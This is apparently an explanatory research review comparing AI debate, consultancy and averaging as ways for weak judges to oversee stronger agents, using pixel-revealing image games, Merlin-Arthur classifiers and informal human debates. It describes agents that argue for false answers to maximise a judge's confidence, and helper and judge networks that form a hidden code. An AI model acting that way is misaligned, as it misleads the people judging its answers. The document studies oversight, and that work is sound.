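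A classifier that saw whole images did better on the altered clothing (97.00% correct) than on the original (90.51%). The alteration used a different formula for each class, so it may have left traces that identify the class. This makes the altered collections a poor guide to how debate would work on natural images, though they are still useful for testing a judge with little evidence.

The game differed from the 2018 version in several ways:

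| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of evidence | one nonzero pixel | one cell, which may be empty |
| Amount revealed | four or six pixels | four cells, a ninth of the image |
| Answers | experimenters assign a true and a false digit | the first agent picks any class, and the opponent names none |
| Goal | a higher logit than the other player's digit | a high or low probability for the first agent's class |
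| Choice of moves | tree search with 10,000 rollouts | exact calculation |
| Comparison | random pixels | random cells, a single agent, and an average over all masks |

The larger cells did not make the judge's task much easier. The judge named the right digit from one random mask about as often as the 2018 judge did from six pixels. Many random cells contain only background, whereas every pixel revealed in 2018 lay on the pen stroke.

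Exact calculation was possible because there are only 58,905 ways to choose four cells out of 36. The program ran the judge once on each combination and stored the probabilities. It then worked backward from the end of the game. For every position with three revealed cells, it looked up which fourth cell was best for the player whose turn it was, then used those results to find the best third cell, and so on. This ruled out the search errors that complicated the 2018 results.

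### An agent that chooses its own answer

The game with a single agent is called consultancy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) defines it for experiments with language models as a game in which one AI tries to convince a judge that asks questions. The pixel judge cannot ask questions, so the consultant names a class and reveals four cells.

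Who picks the consultant's answer also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that some comparisons of debate and consultancy force the agents to defend assigned positions. A consultant may then have to argue for a false answer even when the true one would be easier to defend. The consultant in the 2026 game lies only when a false class can win more of the judge's confidence than the true one.

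Let p(c | m) be the probability that the judge gives to class c when it sees mask m. The three methods pick their answers as follows:

- **Consultancy:** the class c with the highest value of max_m p(c | m). The agent looks for the single most convincing mask.
- **Two-turn debate:** the class c with the highest value of max_x min_y p(c | x, y). The agent reveals two cells, x, knowing that the opponent will reply with the two cells, y, that hurt its class most.
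- **Averaged judge:** the class c with the highest average of p(c | m) over all 58,905 masks.

In four-turn debate, the agent and its opponent take turns revealing one cell each. The opponent always moves last.

The study measures success in two ways. *Selection accuracy* is how often the agent names the true class. *Judge accuracy* is how often the judge ranks the true class first after seeing the four cells. On the same image, either the agent or the judge can be right while the other is wrong.

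Suppose the image is a 5. If the agent names 5, the opponent can reduce the judge's probability for 5 to 30%, with 45% for 6. If the agent names 6, the opponent can reduce its probability to 10% by revealing part of the 5's top bar. Suppose every other digit would do even worse. The agent then correctly names 5, because 30% is the best it can get. But the judge wrongly classifies the image as a 6, which has the highest probability at the end of that debate.

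A consultant at full strength always has equal selection accuracy and judge accuracy. If the judge preferred another class on the consultant's chosen mask, the consultant would have done better to name that class.

Selection accuracy is the study's main measure because people would rely on the agent's answers after training. Judge accuracy matters more if people want to draw their own conclusions from the evidence.

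### The results with a frozen judge

The table gives the results on the 10,000 test images of each collection. The consultancy and debate columns show selection accuracy at full strength.

| Images | One random mask | Consultancy | Four-turn debate | Average over all masks | Classifier that sees the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.59% | 90.44% | 95.30% | 93.53% | 99.24% |
| MNIST, altered | 57.99% | 71.95% | 93.32% | 94.73% | 99.74% |
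| Fashion-MNIST | 66.66% | 72.59% | 79.61% | 79.41% | 90.51% |
| Fashion-MNIST, altered | 55.61% | 50.62% | 73.56% | 72.50% | 97.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.30% | 40.86% | 47.83% | 49.09% | 70.88% |
| CIFAR-10, altered | 31.04% | 31.53% | 40.33% | 44.35% | 69.62% |

Debate beat consultancy on all six collections, by 5 to 23 percentage points. The results of two-turn and four-turn debate differed by at most about 0.3 points.

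Compared with debate, consultancy did worst on the altered digits and clothing. On the altered clothing, the judge picked the right class less often with the consultant's evidence than with random evidence. On both versions of CIFAR-10, the consultant improved on a random mask by less than two points, even though it could see the whole image and search every mask.

Good evidence was almost always available. The judge would have been right on 99.74% of the altered digits if it had seen the mask that best supported the full-view classifier's answer. But on 28% of them, some other mask made the judge even more confident in a false digit. The consultant named that digit instead, because it chose whichever answer it could make the judge most confident in, whether or not it was true.

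Debate's lead was smaller on judge accuracy. With unaltered digits, the judge's own top class was right after 89.86% of four-turn debates, compared with 90.44% for the consultant. Debate was ahead by 2 to 14 points on the other five collections. The opponent uses its two cells to confuse the judge about the agent's class, even when that class is correct, which seriously handicaps a judge that sees only four cells. The study suggests a version in which the agent reveals three cells and the opponent one.

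### Why averaging is hard to beat

The averaged judge did better than debate on three of the six collections and worse on the other three. At full strength, debate ranged from 1.8 points above the average to 4.0 points below it.

Averaging works well because the judge's mistakes vary from mask to mask and tend to cancel out. If the judge answers 5 on half of the masks of a 5, 6 on 30% and 8 on 20%, always with equal confidence, a single random mask gives the right answer half the time, but 5 always has the highest average. The debates' errors probably canceled out in the same way when the camp team trained its classifier.

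This benefit doesn't require many masks. In a separate run on the altered clothing, with a different network as the judge, averaging over 256 random masks gave 64.36% accuracy, and averaging over all 58,905 gave 64.57%. On CIFAR-10, 144 masks gave 45.75% and the full set gave 46.12%. On most of these collections, a few hundred calls to the judge would have replaced both agents with little or no loss of accuracy.

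This makes the average a demanding comparison for debate, but it is not a judge limited to four cells. Each cell appears in one ninth of the masks, or 6,545 of them, so the average depends on every cell in the image. The judge sees only four cells at a time, but the procedure as a whole uses all 36. In a debate, the judge's verdict rests on the four cells that the players revealed. (The players themselves used the judge's response to every mask to choose those cells, so debate did not save any computation here.)

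The limit of four cells at a time still matters. Averaging would not help with an exclusive-or question about five cells, each equally likely to be light or dark, because every mask of four cells would be uninformative. The limit may partly explain why the averaged judge reached only 49.09% on CIFAR-10, while a classifier that saw whole photographs reached 70.88%.

Averaging is also less promising outside image classification. A person who has to answer a question about a long book would learn little from most random sets of four lines, and reading thousands of such sets would take longer than reading the book. According to the study, people's average judgment from random excerpts might also lean toward a wrong answer. The averaged judge scores high on these images because random parts of them usually point, if weakly, to the right class.

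### How a stronger consultant gives worse answers

The study also varied how hard the agents tried to find the best evidence. Each agent ranked its options and chose at random among the top k, a method called quantilization. With k = 1, the agent always takes the best option, and with the largest possible k, it chooses at random from all its options.

For each class, the consultant finds the k masks that make the judge most confident in it. It names the class with the highest average confidence over those k masks, then reveals one of them at random. A small invented example with five masks and an image of a 5 shows how k can change the answer:

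| Mask | Judge's probability of a 5 | Judge's probability of a 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 97% |
| B | 90% | 5% |
| C | 85% | 10% |
| D | 70% | 20% |
| E | 60% | 30% |

With k = 1, the consultant compares the best mask for each digit. The 6 wins by 97% to 90%, so the consultant lies. With k = 2, it compares the average of the best two masks for each digit, and the 5 wins by 87.5% to 63.5%. With k = 5, it averages over all the masks, and the 5 wins by 61.4% to 32.4%. Only the strongest consultant (k = 1) gives the wrong answer, because only it can rely entirely on mask A.

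With real images, such a mask may be extremely rare. Suppose six of the 58,905 masks fool the judge completely. A random choice would find one of them about 0.01% of the time. A consultant that chooses at random from the top 1% (589 masks) would find one at most about 1% of the time. A consultant with k = 1 would find one every time. In general, an agent that chooses at random from the top fraction q of its options is at most 1/q times as likely to pick any given option as an agent that chooses at random from all of them.

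When k is at its maximum, the consultant chooses the same answer as the averaged judge. It is therefore "weak" only in its choice of evidence, since it still needs the judge's verdict on every mask to decide which class to name. The class was never random, because random guessing would be right only about 10% of the time.

From this starting point, the consultant's selection accuracy fell almost steadily as the consultant became stronger, and it fell on all six collections. The total decline was 3.1 points on ordinary digits, 22.8 on altered digits and 21.9 on altered clothing.

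On five of the six collections, judge accuracy rose at first and fell only when the consultant was close to full strength. For the altered digits, it rose from 57.99% with random masks to a peak of 79.46%, then fell to 71.95%. Moderate selection gives the judge more informative cells than chance would, but extreme selection gives it cells that it misreads. On ordinary digits, accuracy kept rising up to full strength, so misleading masks did less damage there.

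In debate, both players chose at random among their top k moves, and selection accuracy stayed close to the averaged judge's at every strength. The largest decline at full strength was 4.0 points, on altered CIFAR-10. The values of k cannot be compared with those for consultancy, because a debater in the four-turn game chooses among at most 36 cells each turn, while a consultant chooses among 58,905 masks.

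These weakened agents are only a rough model of less capable ones. Each agent had access to the exact odds of every random choice that would follow its own, which no person playing the game could have.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained language models to argue about long texts before a judge that was also a language model. Judges answered more accurately when debaters had trained to win, but not when consultants had trained to persuade. In both this experiment and the pixel experiment, more skill at persuasion favored debate over consultancy, but with images this was because consultancy got worse, while debate hardly improved.

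### What the opponent contributes

The 2026 study concludes that the opponent mainly keeps the agent from reaching the rare masks that fool the judge. It compares this to regularization, the machine learning practice of holding an optimizer back from extreme solutions. On this reading, the opponent adds little by exposing lies that the averaged judge would have missed.

A rare mask loses most of its value when the agent chooses only half of its cells. Suppose four particular cells of a 5 make the judge 97% confident in a 6. In two-turn debate, the agent can reveal two of them, but the opponent has 561 replies and only one completes the mask. Naming 6 helps the agent only if the judge's confidence in 6 also holds up after the other 560 replies. Confidence in the true class has to hold up in the same way, and on most digits it does so better than confidence in any false class.

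The study also varied the two players' strength separately. Making the opponent stronger improved the agent's selection accuracy only slightly, and on altered CIFAR-10 in the four-turn game it made no difference. This supports the study's interpretation that the opponent helps mainly by stopping the agent from assembling a rare mask, since even an opponent that chooses cells almost at random can do that. If the opponent helped mainly by finding the flaw in each lie, making it stronger should have helped much more.

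A stronger opponent also made the judge's own verdict less accurate, while a stronger first agent made it more accurate. A strong opponent is therefore preferable if the goal is for the agent to name true answers, but a weak one is preferable if the judge's top class is taken as the answer.

There is some evidence that debate does more than imitate averaging. On ordinary digits, full-strength debate was right on 177 more images than the averaged judge. Even if the two methods had never made a mistake on the same image, the standard error of that difference would be only about 33 images, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain it. When each method played at its best strength, debate beat consultancy on selection accuracy on all six collections, though by less than one point on four of them:

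| Images | Best consultancy | Best debate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.58% | 95.43% | 1.85 |
| MNIST, altered | 94.73% | 95.65% | 0.92 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.58% | 80.06% | 0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST, altered | 72.50% | 75.37% | 2.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.11% | 49.49% | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10, altered | 44.39% | 44.92% | 0.53 |

These differences could depend on the judge, since the results for each collection come from one frozen network. In the separate run, which used a different network, the average over all masks on altered clothing was about 8 points lower, much more than any difference in the table. Repeating the comparison with several judges would show whether debate's small lead over averaging is reliable.

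The table also makes consultancy look more useful than it would be in practice. The best consultant nearly always selects its evidence at random or almost at random, and the experimenters could identify the best search strength only because they knew the true labels. People who supervise a capable AI system may be unable to limit how hard it searches for persuasive evidence, or to tell when it has searched too hard. With a frozen judge, debate has the practical advantage of avoiding most of the harm from strong search without such a limit. That advantage depends on the judge having weaknesses to exploit, and it largely disappeared when the experimenters trained judges on the cells that agents chose.

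## What changes when the judge is trained on chosen pixels?

When the judge is trained on pixels chosen by agents, a single agent does about as well as two opposing ones. In the 2026 study, a consultant facing a trained judge named the right digit on 95.79% of the MNIST test images, while the first agent in a two-turn debate did so on 92.60%. With the frozen judge, debate led by almost five percentage points.

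The theoretical case for debate assumes that the judge's only weakness is limited computing power. The frozen judge had another weakness, because it treated the agents' chosen pixels as if they were random. Debate's lead with that judge may therefore not be the advantage the theory predicts. To find out, the experimenters trained judges on chosen pixels.

### How the judge learned from the agents

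The program repeated four steps during ten passes through the training images:

1. It takes a batch of 128 labeled images. For each one, the agents search for the answer and cells that work best against the current judge.
2. The judge sees the chosen cells and gives each of the ten classes a probability.
3. The program adjusts the judge slightly so that the true label becomes more probable for those cells.
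4. The agents face the adjusted judge on the next batch and search again.

If four cells of a 5 make the judge confident in a 6, a consultant that finds them will use them. The judge is then trained on those cells with the label 5 and becomes less confident in the 6. Training was stable, probably because only the judge was learning. Two networks that learn against each other can cycle without converging.

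The judge changed after every batch, so the program could not run it on all 58,905 masks each time. Instead, each method could test 1,296 sets of cells per image. The consultant drew 1,296 random masks, two-turn debaters considered 36 pairs of cells each, and four-turn debaters considered six cells per turn (6⁴ = 1,296). The consultant tested only about 2% of the masks and would often have missed the rare ones that fool a frozen judge. Some of its improvement may come from this weaker search.

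A separate run suggests that training the judge mattered too. Each consultant had its own judge, trained against that consultant's amount of search. On the altered clothing images, increasing the search from 324 masks to 1,296 raised the consultant's accuracy from 73.57% to 76.58%. On CIFAR-10, increasing it from 144 to 1,296 raised accuracy from 44.94% to 46.98%. With the frozen judge, stronger search had made the consultant's answers worse.

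The trained judge also made better use of chosen evidence than averaging did. In the same run, the better consultant beat the average over all masks by 12 points on the altered clothing and by less than one point on CIFAR-10.

### Showing the judge the agent's answer

In the first set of experiments, the judge saw only cells, just as in 2018 it had seen only pixels. The opponent was again a critic that named no digit of its own, as in the frozen-judge games. After two-turn debates, the judge's top class was correct on 92.30% of images.

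In the second set, the judge also saw the digit that the first agent had named. The agent sees the whole image, but the judge can't rely on its answer, because the agent names whichever digit the judge will rate highest, whether or not it is true. If the judge believed every answer, the agent would have no reason to prefer the true one, and the judge would often be wrong in training. The judge therefore learns to lower its confidence when the cells contradict the answer.

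When the judge could see the agent's answer, consultancy reached 94.42% accuracy on MNIST and two-turn debate with a critic reached 93.37%. The judge nearly always adopted the agent's answer, so selection accuracy and judge accuracy were almost identical. Consultancy scored lower than in the first set, but these judges were also smaller networks, so the drop does not mean that seeing the answer hurt accuracy.

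The experimenters also tested whether identifying which player revealed each cell helps the judge. Debate judges received the two players' cells in separate input channels. Control judges received the chosen cells in random order, with nothing to indicate which player had revealed each one.

| Debate with a critic, MNIST | Judge accuracy, players identified | Judge accuracy, cells shuffled |
|---|---|---|
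| Two turns, answer hidden | 92.30% | 86.98% |
| Four turns, answer hidden | 85.19% | 73.67% |
| Two turns, answer visible | 93.34% | 94.07% |
| Four turns, answer visible | 88.91% | 87.90% |

Knowing who revealed what helped the judge a lot when the answer was hidden, but hardly at all when it was visible. The judge may have used the first agent's cells mainly to guess which digit that agent had named. If so, the gain in the first two rows does not show that the judge learned to weigh an argument against a rebuttal.

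Two-turn debate beat four-turn debate in nearly every comparison, and the experimenters found no clear explanation. The order of turns is probably not the cause, because the two formats had differed by at most 0.3 points with exact search and a frozen judge. The weaker search might be the cause, since a four-turn player chose each cell from at most six candidates, while the 36 random pairs in a two-turn game would typically include about 31 of the 36 cells.

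### What happens when both players name the same answer

A pure critic never has to defend an alternative, so it can cast doubt on a true answer at no cost. The study therefore tried two other scoring rules that make the opponent name a digit as well. If s(c) is the judge's score for class c after all four cells, the first agent's reward under each rule is:

- **Critic:** s(first agent's class).
- **Early answer:** s(first agent's class) − s(opponent's class), where the opponent names its class before any cell is revealed.
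- **Late answer:** the same difference, but the opponent names its class after seeing all four cells.

The opponent may name the same class as the first agent. Suppose the image is a 5, and an agent claiming 5 would beat one claiming any other digit if both chose their cells well. Under the early-answer rule, the opponent does best to name 5 too. The reward is then zero whatever the judge sees, so the players gain nothing by revealing informative cells instead of empty corners.

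Under the late-answer rule, the opponent names whichever class is ahead at the end. If 5 scores 0.40 and 6 scores 0.45, the opponent names 6 and the first agent gets −0.05. If 5 is ahead, the opponent's best choice is 5, and the first agent gets zero. The first agent now has a reason to reveal cells that keep 5 ahead, and the opponent has a reason to reveal cells that put another class ahead.

| MNIST, trained judges | Selection accuracy, answers hidden | Judge accuracy, answers hidden | Selection accuracy, answers visible |
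|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.79% | 95.79% | 94.42% |
| Two-turn debate, critic | 92.60% | 92.30% | 93.37% |
| Two-turn debate, early answer | 93.80% | 58.41% | 94.02% |
| Two-turn debate, late answer | 88.08% | 87.83% | 94.05% |

As expected, the revealed cells were not useful evidence under the early-answer rule. When the judge could not see the answers, its accuracy fell to about what the frozen judge achieved with one random mask. The answers were still useful, because the first agent named the right digit 93.80% of the time.

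The late-answer rule made the cells informative again, but the agent's answers got worse by almost six points. When the judge could see the answers, the three rules gave nearly the same result, so the case for answering late depends on whether anyone needs to learn from the evidence. Another remedy would be to forbid identical answers, which is easy with digits. For open questions, nobody has a reliable way to tell whether two answers really differ.

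With trained judges, no form of debate clearly beat consultancy. Debate's largest leads were 0.77 points on altered clothing and 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, where both methods searched 144 masks. The CIFAR-10 lead is about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

The experimenters also abandoned a design in which the judge learned only to predict whether the agent's answer was correct. Ten of the 13 judges trained this way ended with selection accuracy of about 10%, the same as guessing, although their training error fell steadily. Once most answers are false, a judge can do well at this task by rejecting every answer, which gives the agent no reason to name the true one.

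### One bit of argument per cell

The agents in these games could not explain their evidence. To test a minimal form of argument, the experimenters ran a version that let the agents attach a 0 or a 1 to each cell they revealed. The symbols had no meaning in advance, so the judge had to learn during training what they meant, if anything. A control version was the same except that it had no symbols. The tests used altered clothing and CIFAR-10 images, the late-answer rule, and judges that saw the answers.

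The extra bits changed debate's selection accuracy by less than half a point in either direction, and consultancy did slightly worse with them. The judge responded to the bits, but the agents mostly used them to repeat their answers, which the judge could already see. In the debates, 70% to 87% of the information in each of the first agent's bits was about its answer. Less than 2% of the information in any bit was about the true class beyond what the answer already conveyed.

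We can infer little from this about arguments in words, because they can use meanings that the judge already knows. Training may also have failed to find a better way to use the bits.

### When the judge and a helper share a code

A judge trained on chosen evidence can settle on a private code with an agent that wants it to be right, like the giraffe that could mean "dog" in Milli and colleagues' work. Freezing the judge avoids this risk. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the problem with pictures of boats and islands. Sea and sky appear equally often in both classes, so neither shows which class a picture belongs to. But if the agent always shows the sea for a boat and the sky for an island, the judge can learn the code and classify every picture correctly.

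They produced such a code with census records. A helper showed a classifier one fact about each person, and the classifier had to pick out the men. A penalty discouraged the helper from showing the person's sex. The helper learned to show education for men and weekly working hours for women, so its choice of fact revealed the person's sex.

Their remedy is to add a second selector that tries to mislead the judge. They call the judge Arthur, the helper Merlin and the deceiver Morgana, after a type of proof in complexity theory. Arthur sees evidence from one selector at a time, without knowing which, and may answer "don't know". If Arthur takes the sky to mean an island, Morgana can show him the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur then has to stop relying on sea and sky, and Merlin has to find evidence that Morgana cannot copy.

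Wäldchen and colleagues then required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time on the census records. Merlin went back to showing people's sex despite the penalty. A larger penalty made Merlin hide it, but Arthur's accuracy dropped to 45%, close to chance.

The 2026 study does not need a separate Morgana, because its consultant claims whatever it can make most convincing. Given a picture of an island, the consultant could show the sea and claim that the picture shows a boat. Training would then penalize the judge for accepting sea as a code for "boat".

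### What the deceiver guarantees

Wäldchen and colleagues measure *completeness*, the probability that Arthur names the right class from Merlin's evidence, and *soundness*, the probability that Morgana's evidence does not lead Arthur to a wrong class. For soundness, "don't know" counts as a success.

The min-max theorem assumes that Merlin's strategy is fixed, Arthur responds to it as well as possible, and Morgana plays perfectly against Arthur. Let ε be the share of images on which Arthur fails, either because Merlin cannot convince it of the right class or because Morgana can convince it of a wrong one. By the theorem, there is a set containing at least 1 − ε of the images on which Merlin's evidence completely determines the class.

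This is because, once we remove every image on which Arthur fails, Merlin's evidence for a remaining boat cannot appear in any remaining island. Arthur answers "boat" when it sees this evidence, so if an island contained it, Morgana could use it to make Arthur fail, and we would already have removed that island.

The guarantee does not cover the removed images, and a few of them can make a large difference. In the earlier example of fish and fruit, Arthur fails only on the two crowded pictures. But each fish appears in one picture of each class, so over all 14 pictures, seeing a particular fish gives no information about the class.

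A second theorem covers the full set of images. It concerns *precision*, the probability that an image containing Merlin's evidence belongs to the class Merlin was arguing for. For two equally common classes, the average precision is at least

1 − ε_c − r / (1 − ε_c + r), where r = κ × ε_s / α

- ε_c and ε_s are the failure rates for completeness and soundness, each taken for the class where it is worse.
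- κ measures how far evidence that is spread over many images in one class is packed into a few images in the other. It is 6 for the fish and fruit.
- α compares Morgana's success at finding Merlin's kind of evidence with Merlin's own.

If both of Arthur's failure rates are 5% and κ and α are 1, the precision is at least 90%. If κ is 6 instead, the guarantee drops to 71%. The failure rates are easy to measure on test images, but κ is generally too hard to calculate for real data, so the guarantee depends on assuming that κ is small.

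Wäldchen and colleagues checked this assumption on MNIST by training Arthur to tell 2s from 4s and 6s from 9s. Small pieces of these digits recur often enough to measure precision directly. One piece that Merlin chose from a 4, for example, appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s. The measured precision was always above the calculated minimum, slightly when Merlin could show many pixels and far above it when Merlin could show very few.

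Another test used the digits 1 to 5 and compared training with and without Morgana. Without Morgana, Arthur made few errors even when Merlin could show only a few pixels. Those pixels had become less informative because the two networks were using a code. With Morgana, Arthur made more errors when shown only a few pixels, but the pixels it saw were highly informative. A trained judge's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a person could learn anything from what the judge was shown.

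### A debate in which no single item is informative

The guarantee requires Arthur to judge each selector's evidence separately. In a debate, the judge sees both players' evidence together, and Wäldchen and colleagues give a counterexample in which the guarantee fails as a result. It extends the earlier example of paired numbers. The pairs (3, 4) and (5, 6) belong to the first class, (3, 2) and (5, 4) belong to the second, and the pattern continues in both directions. Every number appears once in each class, so a single number gives no information about the class.

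The honest player again reveals the smaller number, and the judge picks the largest pair that fits:

| Actual pair | Class | Number revealed | Pairs that fit | Judge's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | second | 2 | (1, 2), (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| (3, 4) | first | 3 | (3, 2), (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| (5, 4) | second | 4 | (3, 4), (5, 4) | (5, 4) |
| (5, 6) | first | 5 | (5, 4), (5, 6) | (5, 6) |

The liar can only repeat this number or complete the pair, so the judge is right every time. If the judge had to classify from each player's number separately, even the best strategy would leave both failure rates at one third.

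This is a problem for anyone who wants to see from the winning evidence why the answer is right. It is not an objection to debate as a way of getting true answers, since the judge never makes a mistake.

### From pixels to concepts

Merlin-Arthur training on pixels works poorly with larger and more varied photographs. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) has the selectors choose concepts instead of pixels. A separate, fixed network first scores each photograph against a long list of words and phrases. Merlin and Morgana each pick 32 of these concepts, and Arthur classifies the photograph using only the scores of the chosen concepts.

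| Photographs | Completeness, pixels | Completeness, concepts | Soundness, pixels | Soundness, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 15.27% | 83.32% | 96.31% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 35.06% | 67.04% | 99.65% | 99.94% |
| COCOLogic (classes defined by logical rules) | 42.57% | 75.42% | 97.70% | 97.87% |

The pixel version's high soundness is not much of an achievement, because a judge that always answers "don't know" would have perfect soundness. The gain in completeness is large, but some of it probably comes from the concept network's earlier training on a huge collection of captioned images.

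Concepts are also weaker evidence than pixels, because a concept score is another network's estimate rather than a fact about the image. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that that network's errors and biases carry over to the result. They also treat the precision guarantee as motivation and do not measure it, because the same exact combination of scores rarely recurs across photographs.

A deceiver can expose misleading evidence only if the training images contain counterexamples. Turan and colleagues tested this with computer-generated scenes where an irrelevant detail, such as a gray cube, was tied to a class during training but not in the test. With three classes, the concept game did slightly worse than an ordinary classifier using the same concepts (94.21% against 95.04%). When 1% of the training scenes lacked the misleading pattern, the game did better than the classifier (97.11% against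 94.84%).

### Debates that explain a classifier

Other researchers use debates between agents to explain how an existing image classifier reaches its decisions. *Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates* (2022) models the explanation as a zero-sum game in which players raise features their opponents missed. In *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025), one agent argues for the classifier's top class and another for its second choice. The agents take turns presenting visual features, and each may count the other's feature as support for its own side. Teoh, Glocker and colleagues (2025) replace the contest with a cooperative game in which agents select visual symbols until they agree on a class.

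These debates are designed to be faithful to the classifier, whether or not it is right. On photographs of animal faces, the features from Kori and colleagues' debates reproduced a trained classifier's answers 99% of the time, compared with 70% for the best of four standard explanation methods. On human faces, they reproduced 97% of the answers of a classifier with random weights, which was right only 48% of the time. Such a debate can help a person see what a classifier relies on, but winning it does not show that an answer is true.

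### Where would the labels come from?

Both the 2026 judges and Arthur learned from true labels, but debate is meant for situations where those labels are missing. Irving and colleagues kept their judge fixed for this reason. If every question had a label, we would have little need for a judge that sees four cells, because a classifier trained on whole images does better than any debate or consultancy.

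The objection matters less for Merlin-Arthur classifiers, which are meant to make decisions inspectable. A company auditing its hiring software, for example, can use the software's past decisions as labels. The objection also matters less for the 2026 study, which uses its training loop to imitate a judge that understands how the players choose their evidence and does not propose the loop as a practical method.

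The objection limits what the tie between debate and consultancy means in practice. The judge learned from labels to resist the consultant's misleading masks. A person supervising an AI system on questions without known answers would keep some weaknesses because there would be no labels to correct them, and the frozen-judge results suggest that an opponent is most useful when the judge has such weaknesses. But a person who knows the evidence is selected is less naive than the frozen judge.

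A judge could instead practice on questions with known answers and then move on to questions without them. The 2026 judges were tested on new images of the same kind they had trained on, so the study does not show how well their skill would transfer to other kinds. To test this, experimenters could train judges on chosen cells from neatly written digits, then have agents argue about messy ones whose labels are used only for scoring. If consultancy again fell behind debate on the messy digits, an opponent would still help a trained judge.

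## What happened when people debated a hidden picture?

Irving and colleagues also built a version of the game for people, in which the debaters could talk. They found it extremely difficult to lie, but they played only informally and published no quantitative results.

### The cat-or-dog game

Two debaters look at a photograph of a cat or a dog, which a third person, the judge, cannot see. One debater argues for the correct animal and the other for the wrong one. They can say anything, and they can point at parts of the photograph by drawing rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each debater may also reveal one pixel during the debate, and these pixels are the only information the judge can be sure is true.

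OpenAI put the game on a public website in May 2018. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Debate Game teaches you and your friends how to lie* (2018), players uploaded a picture and flipped a coin to decide who would lie. The coin flip matters because people may prefer to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues suggested a similar game in which each debater may reveal one word of a Wikipedia page that the judge has not seen.

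The judge gets far less verifiable evidence than in the digit game. Two pixels of a color photograph reveal almost nothing about the animal in it, so the judge has to learn nearly everything from the conversation.

### How one pixel can support many claims

Suppose Alice is honest and says that a certain pixel is green. Bob, the liar, sees the same photograph and knows whether she is right. If she were wrong, he could win by revealing the pixel. If he leaves the claim alone, he in effect concedes it.

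Bob still has his pixel after conceding, so the same reasoning applies to each of Alice's later claims. She could describe a thousand pixels, and the judge could accept all her descriptions without seeing any of the pixels. Irving and colleagues conclude that the one-pixel limit is not serious, and that the real limits are the length of the debate and whether the judge can follow it.

The argument depends on Bob still having his pixel and on a single exposed lie deciding the debate. (The same threat is why Kovařík and Carey could leave false statements out of their model.)

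A single pixel can also be used to test claims about whole regions. If Alice says that a rectangle is entirely green, Bob can refute her by revealing one pixel that isn't. If she says only that the rectangle contains some green, no single pixel can prove her wrong, but Bob can ask her where the green is. The judge can then check her answer by looking at one pixel.

### Cornering a liar

In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice truthfully says the center of a small rectangle is a cat's green eye. Bob can't deny that the pixel is green, because Alice could reveal it, and he can't admit that it is a cat's eye, so he says the picture shows a dog playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the thin rectangle. Bob needs another lie to explain why it doesn't. The debate goes on until he has no plausible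 explanation for some pixel they disagree about, and Alice reveals it.

Bob's lie about the grass concerned what a green pixel meant, and revealing a pixel cannot directly disprove that kind of lie. Alice could attack it only because it implied something about other pixels.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* has a longer sample debate about a puppy. The honest player, Red, marks a long, floppy ear. Blue marks part of the same ear and calls it the pointed ear of a cat. Red answers that part of the cat's head would have to be in a nearby spot where there are only bricks. Blue says the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. Red replies that there would then be an edge where the bricks cover the animal, but the rectangle at that spot is all one color. Blue resigns.

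Neither player had to reveal a pixel. If Blue had insisted that there was an edge, Blue would have had to say where, and Red could have revealed a pixel there.

Irving and Askell describe the honest strategy as narrowing the disagreement with the liar to smaller and smaller regions. Players can't mechanically halve a dispute about whether a patch is an ear, as they can with the dispute in the prime-counting game, so the honest player has to think of a consequence that the liar can't explain away.

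### How often did the honest player win?

The honest player usually won, according to Irving and colleagues, who write that "as long as agents know how to play it is extremely difficult to lie". They do not report how many games they played, who judged them or how many the liar won, and they left formal experiments to future work. Irving and Askell had still not tried a formal version by the following year. They repeat that the honest player wins most informal games, but they give no numbers either.

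"AI safety via debate" also gives a reason to distrust the result, because the judge can identify the liar without weighing any argument. A judge can ask each player to spend 15 seconds naming as many details of the picture as possible. The honest player just describes what is there, while the liar has to invent consistent details and can't keep up. At OpenAI, the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information to make the game fairer to the liar.

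An AI system might invent a consistent picture as quickly as it could describe a real one, so an advantage that comes from human slowness might disappear when machines debate. Irving and Askell therefore wanted a more careful design, informed by what social scientists know about running such studies, before running a full experiment.

An early user of the website, who played several games and wrote about them in May 2018, noticed the same problem. A liar could make up a photograph before the debate and then describe it, but did not have enough time to prepare for every question. The user suggested giving liars a real picture to describe, either a doctored version of the photograph or the most similar photograph of the other animal.

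A good experiment would give the liars a prepared picture and time to practice, and would show judges only finished transcripts so that hesitation could not give anyone away. If the liars still lost, the honest player's advantage would have to come from the arguments.

### What a single pixel could not settle

The user won several games and became more optimistic about debate, but single pixels settled disagreements less often than expected.

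Drawing boxes worked reliably only for the shape of the pupil. Suppose the player arguing for a cat draws a tall, narrow box around the pupil, and the player arguing for a dog draws a square one. A pixel at the side of the square, outside the narrow box, should be dark if the dog player is right and the color of the iris if the cat player is right. Either player can reveal that pixel. But a cat's pupils widen in dim light, and then both players would draw much the same box.

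Whiskers are strong evidence for a cat, but a single pixel isn't enough to show a whisker. A light pixel could be part of a whisker, white fur or light reflecting off dark fur. To show that it belongs to a thin line, a player would have to build the line out of many small rectangles or read out a long list of pixels. The one-pixel argument covers such a list in principle, since the opponent could challenge any item on it, but in practice the judge would have to turn the list back into a picture.

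Small lies about shade are another weakness. If a liar calls a light gray pixel medium gray, the honest player gains little by revealing it, because a judge who sees one gray square on a blank background can't tell which description is better. Revealing it also uses up the honest player's only reveal, so the liar can then safely call a black pixel white.

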